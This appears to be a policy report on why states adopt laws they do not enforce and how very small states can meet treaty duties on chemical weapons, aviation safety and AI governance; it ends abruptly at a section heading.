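The idea began in sociology. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of organisations becoming similar. They described three processes. Coercive pressure comes from bodies on which an organisation depends. Mimetic copying occurs when an organisation is unsure what to do and imitates one that seems successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals who have learned the same standards.

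All three pressures can affect a government that is writing a control law. The grey list puts coercive pressure on a finance ministry. A justice ministry with no experience of chemical weapons may copy the OPCW's model statute because it has no better guide. Officials who attend the same workshops come home with similar ideas of what a law should contain. None of this involves deceit, and copying a good model can save a small ministry months of work.

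Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) applied the idea to poor countries in *Looking Like a State*. They also argued that governments and ministries can use borrowed forms to hide a persistent failure to do their jobs.

### How mimicry keeps going

A ministry needs legitimacy to keep its budget and foreign support. It can earn this by providing a decent service or by pointing out that it has adopted what international experts call best practice. The second is much easier if nobody checks the service.

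Donors have their own reasons to accept laws that are passed but not enforced. An aid agency can report each year how many training sessions it held and how many reforms a government enacted, while better policing or licensing takes far longer and may never come. So an official who gets a bill through parliament has satisfied everyone who was watching, and staff lower down have little reason to do more than follow the rules.

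When the law fails, the usual remedies are a better law, more training, more money or a separate unit to run the donor's project. Pritchett and colleagues think these remedies do so much harm because each is sensible. The separate unit may do well while the ministry around it stays the same and the people who might have reformed the ministry draft the next law.

Asking too much of a new office can also leave it weaker than before. *Capability Traps* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010) calls this premature load bearing and compares it to driving a heavy truck over the scaffolding of an unfinished bridge. A licensing office that can handle a few simple applications might break down if it suddenly had to judge hundreds of dual-use goods. Its officials might approve everything or sell approvals, and exporters would learn to ignore the office. The paper acknowledges that this sudden collapse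 under stress is a conjecture.

Some rules are safer to copy than others because they work even if people don't understand them, as handwashing does. Copying is riskiest where many officials must use their own judgement in many separate cases. By that standard, a ban on making nerve agent is fairly safe to copy, because it creates the offence at once and police will rarely need it. Export licensing is riskier because officials must assess the goods and the buyer every time. This fits the 1540 Committee's figures, which show that states have made more progress on bans than on controls.

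### Budgets, courthouses and schools

Mozambique's public finances are the clearest example in *Looking Like a State*. After its civil war, the country rewrote its budget laws and installed a modern information system. Under a framework that donors use to grade public financial management, it averaged a B for changing its laws and procedures and a C for putting them into practice. Officials said the new system required management skills they did not have and that nobody had asked them what they needed.

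This is only modest evidence of camouflage. A C grade still means that part of the system works, and Mozambique's overall marks were better than those of any other African country except South Africa and Mauritius. A government that is sincerely reforming will also usually pass laws before it applies them.

In Solomon Islands, foreign donors paid for a modern courthouse and jail after the violence of the early 2000s. The courthouse was used only twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing and magistrates seldom visited. In India, researchers found in 1996 that 48% of teachers in the rural schools they surveyed were absent. The government then spent heavily on buildings, hiring and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure was again 48%. Although these cases do not involve laws, both reforms produced visible changes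 such as new buildings without getting magistrates to visit regularly or reducing teacher absence.

### Uganda's near-perfect laws

On paper, Uganda has had some of the best anti-corruption laws in the world. Global Integrity (2011), which grades safeguards against corruption, gave the country 98 out of 100 for its legal framework and 51 for implementation. In an earlier assessment, its legal score of 99.6 and the gap between its law and practice were both the largest Global Integrity had ever recorded.

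The legal score shows that the expected rules exist, but not that they are well drafted. For example, the comment on whether Ugandans have a legal right to form anti-corruption groups cites the constitution, but also a warning that the country's act on such groups defines them narrowly. The UNCAC Coalition, a network that campaigns on the UN treaty against corruption, reports that Uganda's lack of a witness protection law has hindered prosecutions in high-profile cases.

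Uganda's gap between law and practice seems to have lasted. AllAfrica's *Uganda Slips Further in Latest Global Corruption Ranking* (2026) reports that the country scores 25 out of 100 and ranks 148th of 182. Transparency International Defence & Security's *GDI 2025 Uganda Country Brief* (2026) describes the same pattern in the oversight of the army. Parliament has relatively strong formal powers, but in 2021 the government sent troops to the Democratic Republic of the Congo before parliament had authorised it.

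It is less clear that mimicry is the reason. The UNCAC Coalition blames political interference and a shortage of staff and money. *Effectiveness of anti corruption measures in Uganda* (2024), which draws on interviews, also blames interference but argues that the measures were weak to begin with. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, enforcement is weakest in cases of grand corruption. That could be because politicians protect their friends, but such cases are also the hardest to investigate with a small staff.

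### Sharman's shell companies

*The Money Laundry* (Sharman 2011) examines how money-laundering rules spread. A generation earlier no country had such laws, but by 2011 more countries had standard money-laundering policies than had armed forces. Sharman concluded that the policies bring few benefits and high costs, which fall especially heavily on poor countries.

Sharman tested the rules by asking for offers of the untraceable shell companies they forbid, which hide their real owners, and he bought them without difficulty. This is better evidence than a score, because it does not depend on what a government reports or on an evaluator's impression. A single purchase would prove little, since people break every law, but the ready availability of such companies suggests that the rules have little force.

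Sharman argues that the laws spread because they became "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have", as quoted in a WealthBriefing review. The purchases cannot confirm this, because they show how the laws work, not why governments passed them. A government that feared the blacklist would also pass a law and might then neglect it. The two explanations predict different timing, since governments that want a symbol should legislate even without a threat, while those that fear the blacklist should act when a review approaches.

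Development agencies justify their work on money laundering by its effect on growth, but Williams (2008) found hardly any substantial evidence of such an effect. He attributes the agencies' interest to the aims of the Western states behind them. If he is right, some governments adopted anti-money-laundering laws to solve a problem that mattered more to other countries than to their own.

### Other reasons a law goes unused

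An unapplied law looks the same from abroad whatever the cause, so outsiders need to know what else to look for.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No cases to bring | Little trade or industry of the kind the law covers | Test purchases succeed, or foreign police trace goods to the country |
| No staff or money | Vacant posts and long delays, with more cases once funding arrives | Budgets grow but the number of cases does not |
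| Weak courts | Police open investigations but few trials finish | Police hardly investigate at all |
| Deliberate deception | Officials block or drop cases that reach powerful people | Courts convict powerful people too |
| Mimicry | The government copies a model law before a review, then issues no regulations and gives the office no budget | Officials adapt the law to local needs and keep using it after the review |

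Several of these explanations can be true at once, as they probably are in Uganda. The first matters most for weapons laws, because a country with no chemical industry may never have a chemical weapons case. An absence of prosecutions there doesn't show that the state is failing to apply its law. A better test is whether the law's routine duties are carried out. If it requires traders to report imports of scheduled chemicals, the national authority should have a file of reports, or at least a record of having asked for them.

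### Can anyone prove the idea wrong?

Mimicry is hard to disprove if people apply the label only after a law has failed. Any law that officials ignore then counts as mimicry, whatever the reason, while any law they use counts as reform. "The Iron Cage Revisited" (1983) proposed hypotheses, for example that organisations become more alike when they depend on the same source of money. But finding that states have similar laws would not show that officials fail to apply them.

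Pritchett and colleagues set out to explain how states keep failing, not why, and compare this to studying how thieves rob a bank rather than what made them do it. Different causes can lead to the same technique, so their account does not predict which country will use it.

A government may be trying to apply a law that its officials still barely use after five or ten years, because weak states improve slowly. *Looking Like a State* estimates how long they would need to match Singapore at their past pace. Myanmar scored 2.5 on a scale where Somalia has 1 and Singapore 10, so it had gained at most 1.5 points in sixty years of independence. At that rate, the remaining 7.5 points would take 300 years. The scores are subjective ratings, and the method assumes that every country started from Somalia's level. But even if the weakest states improved as fast as the 20 fastest improvers, most would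 need around 15 years to reach the median developing country, according to the 2010 paper.

A fairer test would compare two laws in the same country that are similarly hard to apply, one passed under foreign pressure and one for domestic reasons. If mimicry is a cause, the law passed under foreign pressure should get less money and produce fewer cases. The case studies and country rankings in the two papers cannot show whether this happens.

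### When officials start to use a neglected law

A neglected law can still be useful later. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 banned American companies from bribing foreign officials, but for more than twenty years prosecutors brought only a few cases a year under it. They began using it heavily in the 2000s, after other rich countries had agreed to pass similar bans, and in 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay American authorities $800 million to settle charges under the act. Because the United States already had capable prosecutors, its experience shows that a state's priorities can change but does not show that a low-capacity state will become able to enforce its laws.

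The Republic of the Congo is closer to that situation. It tightened its neglected diamond controls only after a heavy penalty, its removal from the Kimberley Process in 2004.

Campaigners can also use a law that their government neglects. For Uganda's review under the UN treaty, the Anti-Corruption Coalition Uganda wrote a report on how the country applies its anti-corruption laws. Without those laws, it would have had much less to hold the government to, but there is no sign yet that enforcement has improved.

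Sharman and Chaikin (2009), in *Corruption and Anti-Money-Laundering Systems*, proposed that developing countries use their money-laundering rules against corrupt officials, since the rules give the authorities far more financial information. This depends on somebody in government wanting to investigate colleagues. A new government could just as easily use a dormant law only against its opponents.

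### Seeing past the text

Case statistics are the easiest way to check whether a state applies its law. They can include inspections and refused licences as well as convictions, which helps in countries where few relevant crimes occur. But governments compile the figures themselves, much as they report their own chemical weapons laws to the OPCW, and they can raise the total by pursuing easy cases.

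States find it harder to mislead reviewers who visit than reviewers who only read documents. The Kimberley mission of May 2004 found weaknesses in the Congo that the committee reading documents had missed. But visits take far more work. The members of a FATF team together spend some 50 working days on the visit alone, and the report takes months more. The country's own officials also have to gather the data and host the visitors.

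Test purchases give the most direct answer, and Sharman's purchases show that a single researcher can make them. Test purchases of weapons-related goods would be much harder. The buyer might be committing a crime unless the government had agreed in advance, and a government that knows a test is coming can prepare for it. The obstacles would probably be more legal and diplomatic than financial.

Donors could also change what they reward. Pritchett and colleagues point to "Cash on Delivery" aid, in which a donor and a government agree on a target, the government chooses how to reach it, and the donor pays once a third party has verified the result. This could work for school completion or vaccinations, but it is harder to apply to weapons controls, because a year with no detected smuggling may only mean that nobody noticed it.

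## How can very small states meet the requirement?

Very small states can nearly always meet the lighter requirement of naming an office to deal with the treaty. By July 2025, 192 of the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had named one, while only 130 had complete laws. Small states can also share expert work with their neighbours, as six Caribbean countries do with a single aviation safety regulator. But an office without legal powers can do little more than write letters and hold meetings, and a shared regulator depends on each country's own legislation. The six Caribbean countries were still putting the necessary laws in place more than five years after American officials asked for changes.

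### Small size is not the whole problem

Some of the smallest states have passed complete chemical weapons laws. The OPCW lists Nauru, Palau and Niue as having all seven initial measures, although Niue has fewer than 2,000 people. Eight of the 14 Pacific island members have complete laws, a larger share than in Africa. Vanuatu has a partial one, and the other five have reported none.

In the Caribbean, several small countries have made more progress on legislation than larger ones. Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines have complete laws, and Antigua and Barbuda and Dominica have partial ones. None of these six has more than 200,000 people. The Bahamas, Barbados, Haiti and Jamaica all have more, and none has reported a law.

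A government with few ministries has fewer people to consult about a bill, which may help it pass sooner. But a small state can copy a statute more easily than it can find people to administer it. It may have no government chemist to check customs declarations, and no reason to hire one for a handful of shipments a year. A lighter requirement or an office shared with other states could ease the staffing problem.

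### What a named office can do

A national authority is mainly a contact point and coordinator. According to the OPCW, it deals with the organisation and other members, and plays a crucial role in getting the law passed. It helps prepare the draft, consults ministries and answers their questions, tries to get the bill onto parliament's agenda, and reports the result to the OPCW. An authority can do all this before any law exists.

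The authority needs legal powers for almost everything else. The table below shows how many of the OPCW's 193 members had each legal element in July 2025, according to OPCW figures, and what each element adds to the authority's work.

| What the state has | Members | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A named national authority | 192 | Answering the OPCW and bringing ministries together |
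| Any implementing legislation | 166 | Varies with the law |
| Full penalties for breaking the central ban | 150 | Handing a case to prosecutors |
| A full legal basis for regulations | 142 | Adding detailed rules without a new act |
| Full rules on reporting trade in Schedule 1 chemicals | 136 | Making importers and exporters report |
| All seven initial measures | 130 | Everything the OPCW expects of every member |

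In 42 countries an authority exists but the penalties are incomplete or missing, so prosecuting someone for making nerve agent would depend on whether the general criminal law covered it. In 56 countries the authority lacks full rules for reporting trade in the most tightly controlled chemicals, so a trader may refuse to give it the figures.

Inspections raise the same difficulty. Only 118 members have reported laws that fully secure inspectors' access to chemical plants, and another 12 have partial ones. The Convention requires these powers only of states with plants to declare, so a small island may never need them. If it did, naming an authority would not be enough to give inspectors access.

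### Offices that exist mostly on paper

Some of the 192 authorities seem to do very little. Nine members have never told the OPCW what measures they have taken to implement the Convention, and all of them except Somalia have a national authority. The other eight are Barbados, Benin, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Haiti, Papua New Guinea and Tanzania. Reporting is one of the authority's basic tasks and requires no statute, since a government can report that it has no law yet.

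Of the 26 OPCW members that have an authority but no reported law, 17 did not answer the organisation's 2025 request for updates, though a few were in touch in other ways. The lack of a reply does not prove that an authority has no staff, because one official in a very small ministry may handle a dozen treaties and answer the most urgent letters first.

A national authority can function with a modest structure. The head of a foreign ministry department chairs Oman's, which held its first meeting of 2026 in May, according to the ministry's *National Authority on the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons meets* (2026). Oman has a complete law. The authority's officials presumably do the daily work in their own ministries and need joint meetings only occasionally.

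Resolution 1540 has a similar but looser arrangement, which does not require states to name a point of contact. UNODA reports that 157 states had named one by March 2026, leaving 36 without. A point of contact is easier to provide than a national authority, since it need only be a name and an address. But the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to name a national authority, and the staff who administer it keep asking them to, which probably explains much of why more states have done so.

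What these contacts can do depends on the posts they hold. Haiti's is a diplomat at its mission to the UN in New York. The Marshall Islands has named the head of its foreign ministry, with copies to two ambassadors and three other foreign ministry officials. They can pass on messages, but they do not run customs or license laboratories. Neither country has reported a chemical weapons law. Montenegro's contact, by contrast, is also the secretary of a national body that coordinates work against weapons of mass destruction, so a question sent to her should reach the ministries concerned.

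Contacts also go out of date as officials move. When UNODA's regional coordinator for Africa visited a workshop in Liberia in April 2026, he and Liberian officials discussed updating the country's contacts and revising its 2013 report on Resolution 1540.

The Council of Europe requires a state to name such offices when it deposits its instrument to join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. These offices have regular work because foreign police send them requests. The parties still review the country's law or draft law, as they usually do.

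Requiring a state to name an office before it joins would cost little, be easy to check, and exclude almost nobody. Afghanistan, Haiti and Yemen have all named one under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because almost any state can meet this condition, the other members would learn very little from it about what a state can do. The best argument for starting there is that the office may then press its own government for a law. Having an office has evidently not been enough to produce a law in the 26 countries that have an authority but no law, some of which have belonged to the Convention since 1997.

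### One aviation regulator for six countries

Aviation safety makes demands on a small state similar to those of weapons control. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation, each government must see that its airlines are safe, which takes laws, trained inspectors and an office with authority over the airlines. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well states do this, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators Category 1 if they meet ICAO's standards and Category 2 if they do not.

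The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) does this work for Saint Lucia, Grenada, Dominica, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. All six belong to the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), a regional bloc. They share one team of inspectors instead of having six small ones. The arrangement worked well enough for the group to hold Category 1 from 2007, according to Caribbean News Global.

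In 2019 the FAA reviewed the authority and made 14 recommendations. The authority quickly dealt with 11, many of them administrative, by changing its own practices. OECS's *Communiqué* (2020) explains that the other three required legislative changes in each member state:

- Every member had to finish issuing its safety oversight regulations and publish them officially.
- Every member had to pass legislation on Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, which lets the country where an aircraft is registered transfer some safety duties to the country of the airline that operates it.
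- The members had to amend their legislation so that the authority's director general could issue and revise operating regulations.

The six countries had given the authority the job of supervising airlines, but its head did not yet have the legal power to write the rules he was supposed to apply.

The laws were not ready when the FAA made its next assessment, and on 8 May 2020 it moved the group to Category 2. Airlines from the six countries could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, according to the FAA (2020). They could add flights only by hiring aircraft and crews from an airline that a Category 1 regulator supervised.

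The OECS insisted that the outstanding matters were regulatory and did not call the safety of the region's airlines into question, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. The FAA's Category 2 covers poor inspection procedures and a lack of trained staff as well as missing laws, and the aviation news service ch-aviation reported that the FAA did not say what was wrong. At their emergency meeting two days after the announcement, the region's leaders also accepted ICAO's offer to train the authority's staff and review its structure. So the three laws were probably the largest problem but not the only one.

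### Who pays, and who answers for delays

The member governments fund the authority, and in 2020 some were behind with their contributions. The leaders agreed to settle the arrears and considered following Antigua and Barbuda, which sets aside airport or other fees for its share so that the money does not depend on each year's budget. This suits aviation because every tourist who flies in can pay a small part of the cost, but an office that licensed dangerous chemicals for the same islands would have very few customers to charge.

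Outside governments also help the authority. Canada, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago and the United States back an ICAO support programme that sends technical missions and holds high-level events to keep the members' governments committed. The United States supports the programme even though its own aviation agency has downgraded the authority.

Pooling also makes members depend on one another. The FAA downgraded all six at once, and a country that had finished its own legislation could not recover its rating alone. Montserrat, a British territory that also belongs to OECS, kept Category 1 because the British regulator oversees its aviation, as ch-aviation notes. In this case, relying on a large regulator with its own staff and laws worked better than sharing a small one. But Montserrat can do this because Britain is responsible for it under international law. An independent state would need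 another government willing to take on the work, and its citizens might not want a foreign office to make the decisions.

The leaders told the OECS Commission, the bloc's secretariat, to push the three legal changes through quickly. In March 2025, nearly five years later, the Antiguan cabinet heard that the rating still depended on legislation across the member states, and the authority promised to bring in extra help (Antigua.news, *ECCAA on Track to Regain Category One Status*, 2025). Some time afterwards, the authority's director-general, Anthony Whittier, said it had completed all the major regulatory reforms. Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing* quotes him as saying that two visits by American officials remained, one to prepare for the assessment and one to carry it out. ICAO's programme still lists regaining Category 1 as an aim.

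The experience of Curaçao and St. Maarten, two Dutch Caribbean islands, suggests that separate regulators would not have been faster. Both islands belonged to the Netherlands Antilles until it dissolved in 2010, and its aviation department was in Willemstad, Curaçao. In January of that year, the department's leaders died in the Haiti earthquake while attending a conference. *Not to be overlooked*, an editorial in the St. Maarten newspaper The Daily Herald, cites their deaths as one reason why both islands fell to Category 2. It says that neither has since recovered the higher rating because doing so requires investment, specialised training and particular legislation.

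In October 2026, sixteen years after the downgrade, Curaçao's parliament was preparing to debate a bill meant to help the island reach Category 1, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *MFK Prepares Aviation Reform Legislation Aimed at Securing FAA Category 1 Status*. Curaçao has its own aviation authority. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the need to coordinate six governments does not fully explain the Eastern Caribbean's delay. The earthquake also shows how easily a small regulator, shared or not, can lose most of its expertise in a day.

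### Shared help with weapons laws

Weapons controls have no regional regulator like the ECCAA, but Resolution 1540 has four regional coordinators, covering Africa, Asia and the Pacific, the Americas, and the countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The coordinator for the Americas is based in the counter-terrorism committee of the Organization of American States, according to UNICRI's *1540 Compass* (2024), a journal on the resolution. The Caribbean states share that coordinator with all of Latin America.

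A coordinator matches needs with help, so that governments do not have to deal with each donor separately. At a meeting in Washington in February 2026, the organisations that work on the resolution in Latin America and the Caribbean listed the region's gaps and unanswered requests for assistance. A coordinator can also supply templates and explain what a report should contain, as UNODA's coordinator did in Liberia. But coordinators have no authority over companies or ports, so they cannot replace a missing licensing office in the way that the ECCAA takes the place of six aviation regulators.

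Governments must still coordinate at home. In April 2026, Costa Rica's workshop on its plan for the resolution brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. In a country of 15,000 people, a few officials would have to represent all of those interests, and a two-day workshop would take them away from their other work.

Model laws, such as the OPCW's, reduce the drafting work further. Countries with the same language and similar legal traditions can also borrow one another's statutes with few changes. The OPCW groups countries by language as well as by region, and in the year to July 2025 it signed an agreement to cooperate with the Community of Portuguese-Speaking Countries, which has six African members. São Tomé and Príncipe, one of the smallest of the six, sent the OPCW the text of its legislation for the first time that year, though possibly for unrelated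 reasons.

The best model for a very small state, if its constitution allows it, is a statute that refers to the Convention's annex instead of copying its lists of chemicals. Parliament may then not have to act when the lists change.

The Pacific shows both the value and the limits of this help. The OPCW says that its greater engagement there has improved communication, and that this contributed to Samoa reporting a complete law. But shared lawyers can only draft a law, and the parliaments of the Marshall Islands, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Tuvalu have not passed their drafts. Papua New Guinea has not begun one.

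### Dependence on donors

A few rich governments fund most of the shared help for weapons laws. Germany paid for Costa Rica's workshop, and Spain paid to update UNODA's online course on the resolution. The course has had nearly 2,000 users since 2019. The European Union's export control programme has assisted 53 countries, according to UNICRI. If a donor's priorities change, the help can stop before a country has passed its bill.

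Small islands have particular difficulty competing for this money because their weapons risks look minor. In February 2026, UNODA proposed a training and awareness project tailored to the geography, economies and institutions of small island states. By June it was still looking for partners and funds. UNODA was also seeking support for the work of its coordinator for Asia and the Pacific, so that shared post was not secure either. Officials who met in March to discuss joint projects described funding as increasingly scarce and competitive.

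Members' contributions are not always more reliable, as the Eastern Caribbean arrears show. But a government has more reason to use a shared office it pays for than workshops it receives for free, and more right to complain when the service is poor.

### What neighbours can share and what they cannot

Drafting is the easiest function to share, because every country can use the same definition of a chemical weapon. But shared drafting is of limited help, since nearly all the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention with no reported law already have a draft.

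Technical assessment may offer larger savings. Whether a pump or a chemical matches an entry on a control list is a question of fact, and the answer is the same in every country. India needed several agencies of engineers to answer such questions, but a very small state could send them to a regional office. UNODA has also proposed an AI tool to help national authorities identify controlled items. Ministers will probably want to keep the decision on whether to grant a licence, since a refusal may cause a local firm to lose its business or upset a friendly government. The exporter may also challenge the decision in a national court.

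Small states can also share inspectors, who are expensive to train and may not have enough work in one country. The ECCAA's long period in Category 1 suggests that this can work well. But a visiting inspector has no special right to enter a building unless the host country's law grants one. Each state therefore has to pass at least an act that recognises the shared inspectors and penalises people who obstruct them.

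Policing and prosecution are much harder to share. A court can try a suspect only if it has jurisdiction over them and a criminal law applies where they are or to their nationality. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to extend its penal law to its own nationals abroad, which a regional office cannot do for it. Governments mostly connect their police and prosecutors instead of merging them. Budapest members name offices for this purpose, and in March 2026 officials from Southeast Asian countries discussed using their mutual legal assistance treaty to pursue export control offences. A very small state can get evidence from abroad this way, but it still needs its own prosecutor and judge.

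Each state usually keeps legal responsibility as well. If a shared regulator misses an unsafe airline or an illegal shipment, the other parties to the treaty will hold the government concerned responsible. Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention is an exception, because it relieves a state of responsibility for a safety duty that it transfers to another state. It does not cover transfers to a regional office, and the Convention had to be amended to allow even transfers between states. A treaty meant to let very small states rely on their neighbours could include a similar clause.

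The power to write rules is perhaps the most useful one to share, because once a director general can revise technical regulations, the member states need not legislate every time a standard changes. Parliaments may find this power hard to give up. Each state must still pass the first act, which allows an official who answers to six governments to make rules that bind its own citizens.

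## Do plans for an international AI agency ask members for a national law?

Most plans call for members to regulate AI at home, but none makes a national law a condition of membership. Only two make it a condition of trade, so that a state without one would lose access to AI markets or to advanced chips. The arrangements that governments have made require much less. The Council of Europe's convention on AI obliges its parties to act after they join, but the action does not have to be legislation. Neither the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization nor the US-led Pax Silica seems to require a law.

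### Certifying states instead of companies

The most detailed plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions (states and their regulatory systems) and leave companies to national regulators. The plan excludes military AI and focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

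National regulators would do the inspecting to protect the leading companies' technical secrets. If an international body inspected these companies, its staff would probably learn how they build their models, and that knowledge could spread.

Certification would work like this:

1. A group of states and their regulators agree on minimum standards.
2. The IAIO checks whether a state has written the standards into its statutes and can reliably enforce them.
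3. Certified states pass import rules that admit an AI product only if its whole supply chain lies in certified jurisdictions.
4. They may also stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to states without a certificate.

A state that never legislates would not break a treaty under this plan, but it would lose customers. The plan makes a national law a condition of market access, much as the Kimberley Process made such a law a condition of selling diamonds. Its check on enforcement is modeled on FATF's effectiveness ratings.

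In a stricter version, the IAIO would certify a state only if its own law contained the trade restrictions. When a state breaks an ordinary agreement, the others must decide to punish it, and each would prefer that somebody else did. If every member's law already bans trade with uncertified states, the punishment is automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues would give states some lead time before this requirement applied.

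### What a small state would have to do

Each state could choose how to regulate, but the report sketches a system with three kinds of licence. They would cover models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations), the firms that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A developer would have to send its regulator details of a model before training it. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed AI firm and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

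Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a low-capacity state could not staff such a regulator. They suggest that the IAIO could examine firms on the state's behalf, while the state provided the legal penalties. The IAIO could also send experts to help build a regulator. Their precedent is the Kyrgyz Republic, where specialists from four countries trained aviation officials on site after an ICAO audit in 2016. Three other countries donated training courses.

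This would make the licensing part of the law affordable, especially for a state with no frontier developers to license. The trade restrictions look harder to carry out. Under the import standard, anyone who used AI to develop a product would have to use a model from a certified jurisdiction. Customs officers cannot check this by inspecting the goods, and the IAIO's monitoring service would cover AI firms, not ports. Many states have struggled to implement even Resolution 1540's controls on physical goods. The claim that developing states could take part "at low cost" is therefore more convincing for the plan's basic version than for the strict one.

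### Objections to certification

Trager and colleagues themselves note that the strict version needs more political will at the start, because the founding states must change their trade laws and not just promise to consider it. They also note that if a large market left, others might drop the requirement, and the regime would fall back to its weaker form or collapse.

Trade law is another obstacle. The restrictions might have to pass the World Trade Organization's "necessity test", which asks:

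- how important the public interest is;
- how much the measure contributes to it;
- how far the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

According to the report, well-designed controls should pass, partly because they would follow international standards. It also cites the exceptions that trade treaties make for essential security interests. The question about alternatives seems the hardest to answer. A country whose firms sell harmless accounting software could argue that importers should test the product instead of banning it because of where the underlying model was trained.

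Software is also harder to stop at a border than goods are. The report concedes that export controls would have to keep evolving to deal with this, but an uncertified developer could still offer its model online to anyone.

The precedents are weaker than they look. Trager and colleagues cite the rise in FATF's pass rate, but that rate measures whether countries have the required laws, and countries did far worse on results. The report also notes that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite a vast increase in passengers, but better aircraft must account for much of the decline.

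The Eastern Caribbean's long wait to regain its American safety rating shows how certification can hurt small states. Its airlines could keep their existing flights. A full ban on uncertified AI products would be harsher, although the IAIO could presumably limit its penalty in the same way.

An IAIO certificate might not be enough. Setting good standards may require knowledge that the leading states refuse to share, so the report allows for states that run their own assessments, as the FAA does in aviation. A small state might then have to satisfy the United States or China as well as the IAIO.

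### Withholding chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would penalise states by restricting trade, as the IAIO plan would. It would forbid a state to import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

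Chips are easier to control than software. Many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, according to Belfield, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' lists has six to 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore enforce the rule. Belfield accepts that this argument weakens if developers learn to train models with much less computing power or across many sites.

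How much Belfield's proposal would require of a low-capacity state depends on which wording applies. The abstract requires a certified "frontier regulation regime", which sounds like a statute. The introduction requires only that a country comply with the agency's safeguards, which a state where nobody trains frontier models might do without passing a law. The difference would matter even to states that don't plan to build such models, because running AI on a large scale also takes advanced chips.

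Belfield's regulation would also reach fewer firms, because it would start at about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the IAIO report's example threshold. Belfield expects it to affect only five to ten of the world's biggest companies. A country that hosts none of them would be passing a law that applies to no one there, as many members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have done.

### Standards and incentives

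*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an Advanced AI Governance Organization but does not make a national law a condition of joining. The organization would set standards, help states put them into practice and perhaps monitor compliance. Shared standards would save national regulators from working out the necessary rules themselves.

The paper leaves open the question of how to get states to take part. It suggests that access to AI technology or computing resources could depend on participation, and that states might refuse AI imports from countries the organisation had not certified. It also describes a possible second body, a Frontier AI Collaborative, which could offer safe technology to countries that agreed to enact stricter regulation. This reward is the closest the paper comes to asking for a national law. It would suit a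 government that needs AI tools and has no AI exports to lose.

Ho and colleagues also consider a club of like-minded states. A club can decide faster, but other countries may be harder to recruit later. Requiring members to pass a national law before joining would probably produce the same trade-off, because the states that already have laws would write the standards for everyone else.

### Two treaty proposals from 2025

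*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. AI development above a set amount of computing power would need close oversight, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. An institute can order a private company to stop only if a law gives it that power, so the treaty would need domestic legislation, at least in the countries where such companies operate.

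The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The paper gives annotated example text for a treaty to stop anyone, including private firms, from building AI that far surpasses human abilities. Each party would therefore need rules that bind private firms, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention do under Article IV.

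The draft describes its numerical limits as best guesses. It notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to settle the details of inspections with the IAEA, and a real AI treaty might do the same. If negotiators extended that approach to domestic law, a country with no large data centres could agree to much lighter duties than one with hundreds. The IAEA already has simplified arrangements for states with very little nuclear material.

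### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe adopted its framework convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject, in May 2024. The Council's 46 members negotiated it with the European Union and 11 other states, and it is open to countries outside Europe, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. It is mainly a human rights treaty but also aims to protect democratic institutions.

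According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, parties must adopt suitable "legislative or other measures" that reflect how severe and how likely the risks are. This is lighter than the Chemical Weapons Convention's demand for penal legislation, because a government can use administrative measures where they are enough and a country with few AI risks can do less. Parties report on their measures within two years of joining, so any examination comes after entry.

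The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party may either apply the same obligations or take other appropriate measures. Since private companies build most frontier AI, a state could meet the convention's terms without a frontier AI law.

The convention takes effect once five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. The signatories include the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel, Ukraine and the EU. The European Parliament backed EU ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but EU member governments still had to give final approval, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU already has its own AI Act.

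When North Macedonia signed the convention, its government planned to analyse it and align national law with it before ratifying, according to the Macedonian news site Meta.mk. Canada and Australia take the same cautious approach with other treaties, though this convention does not require it. The justice minister, Igor Filkov, welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to the country's legal system.

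### The World AI Cooperation Organization

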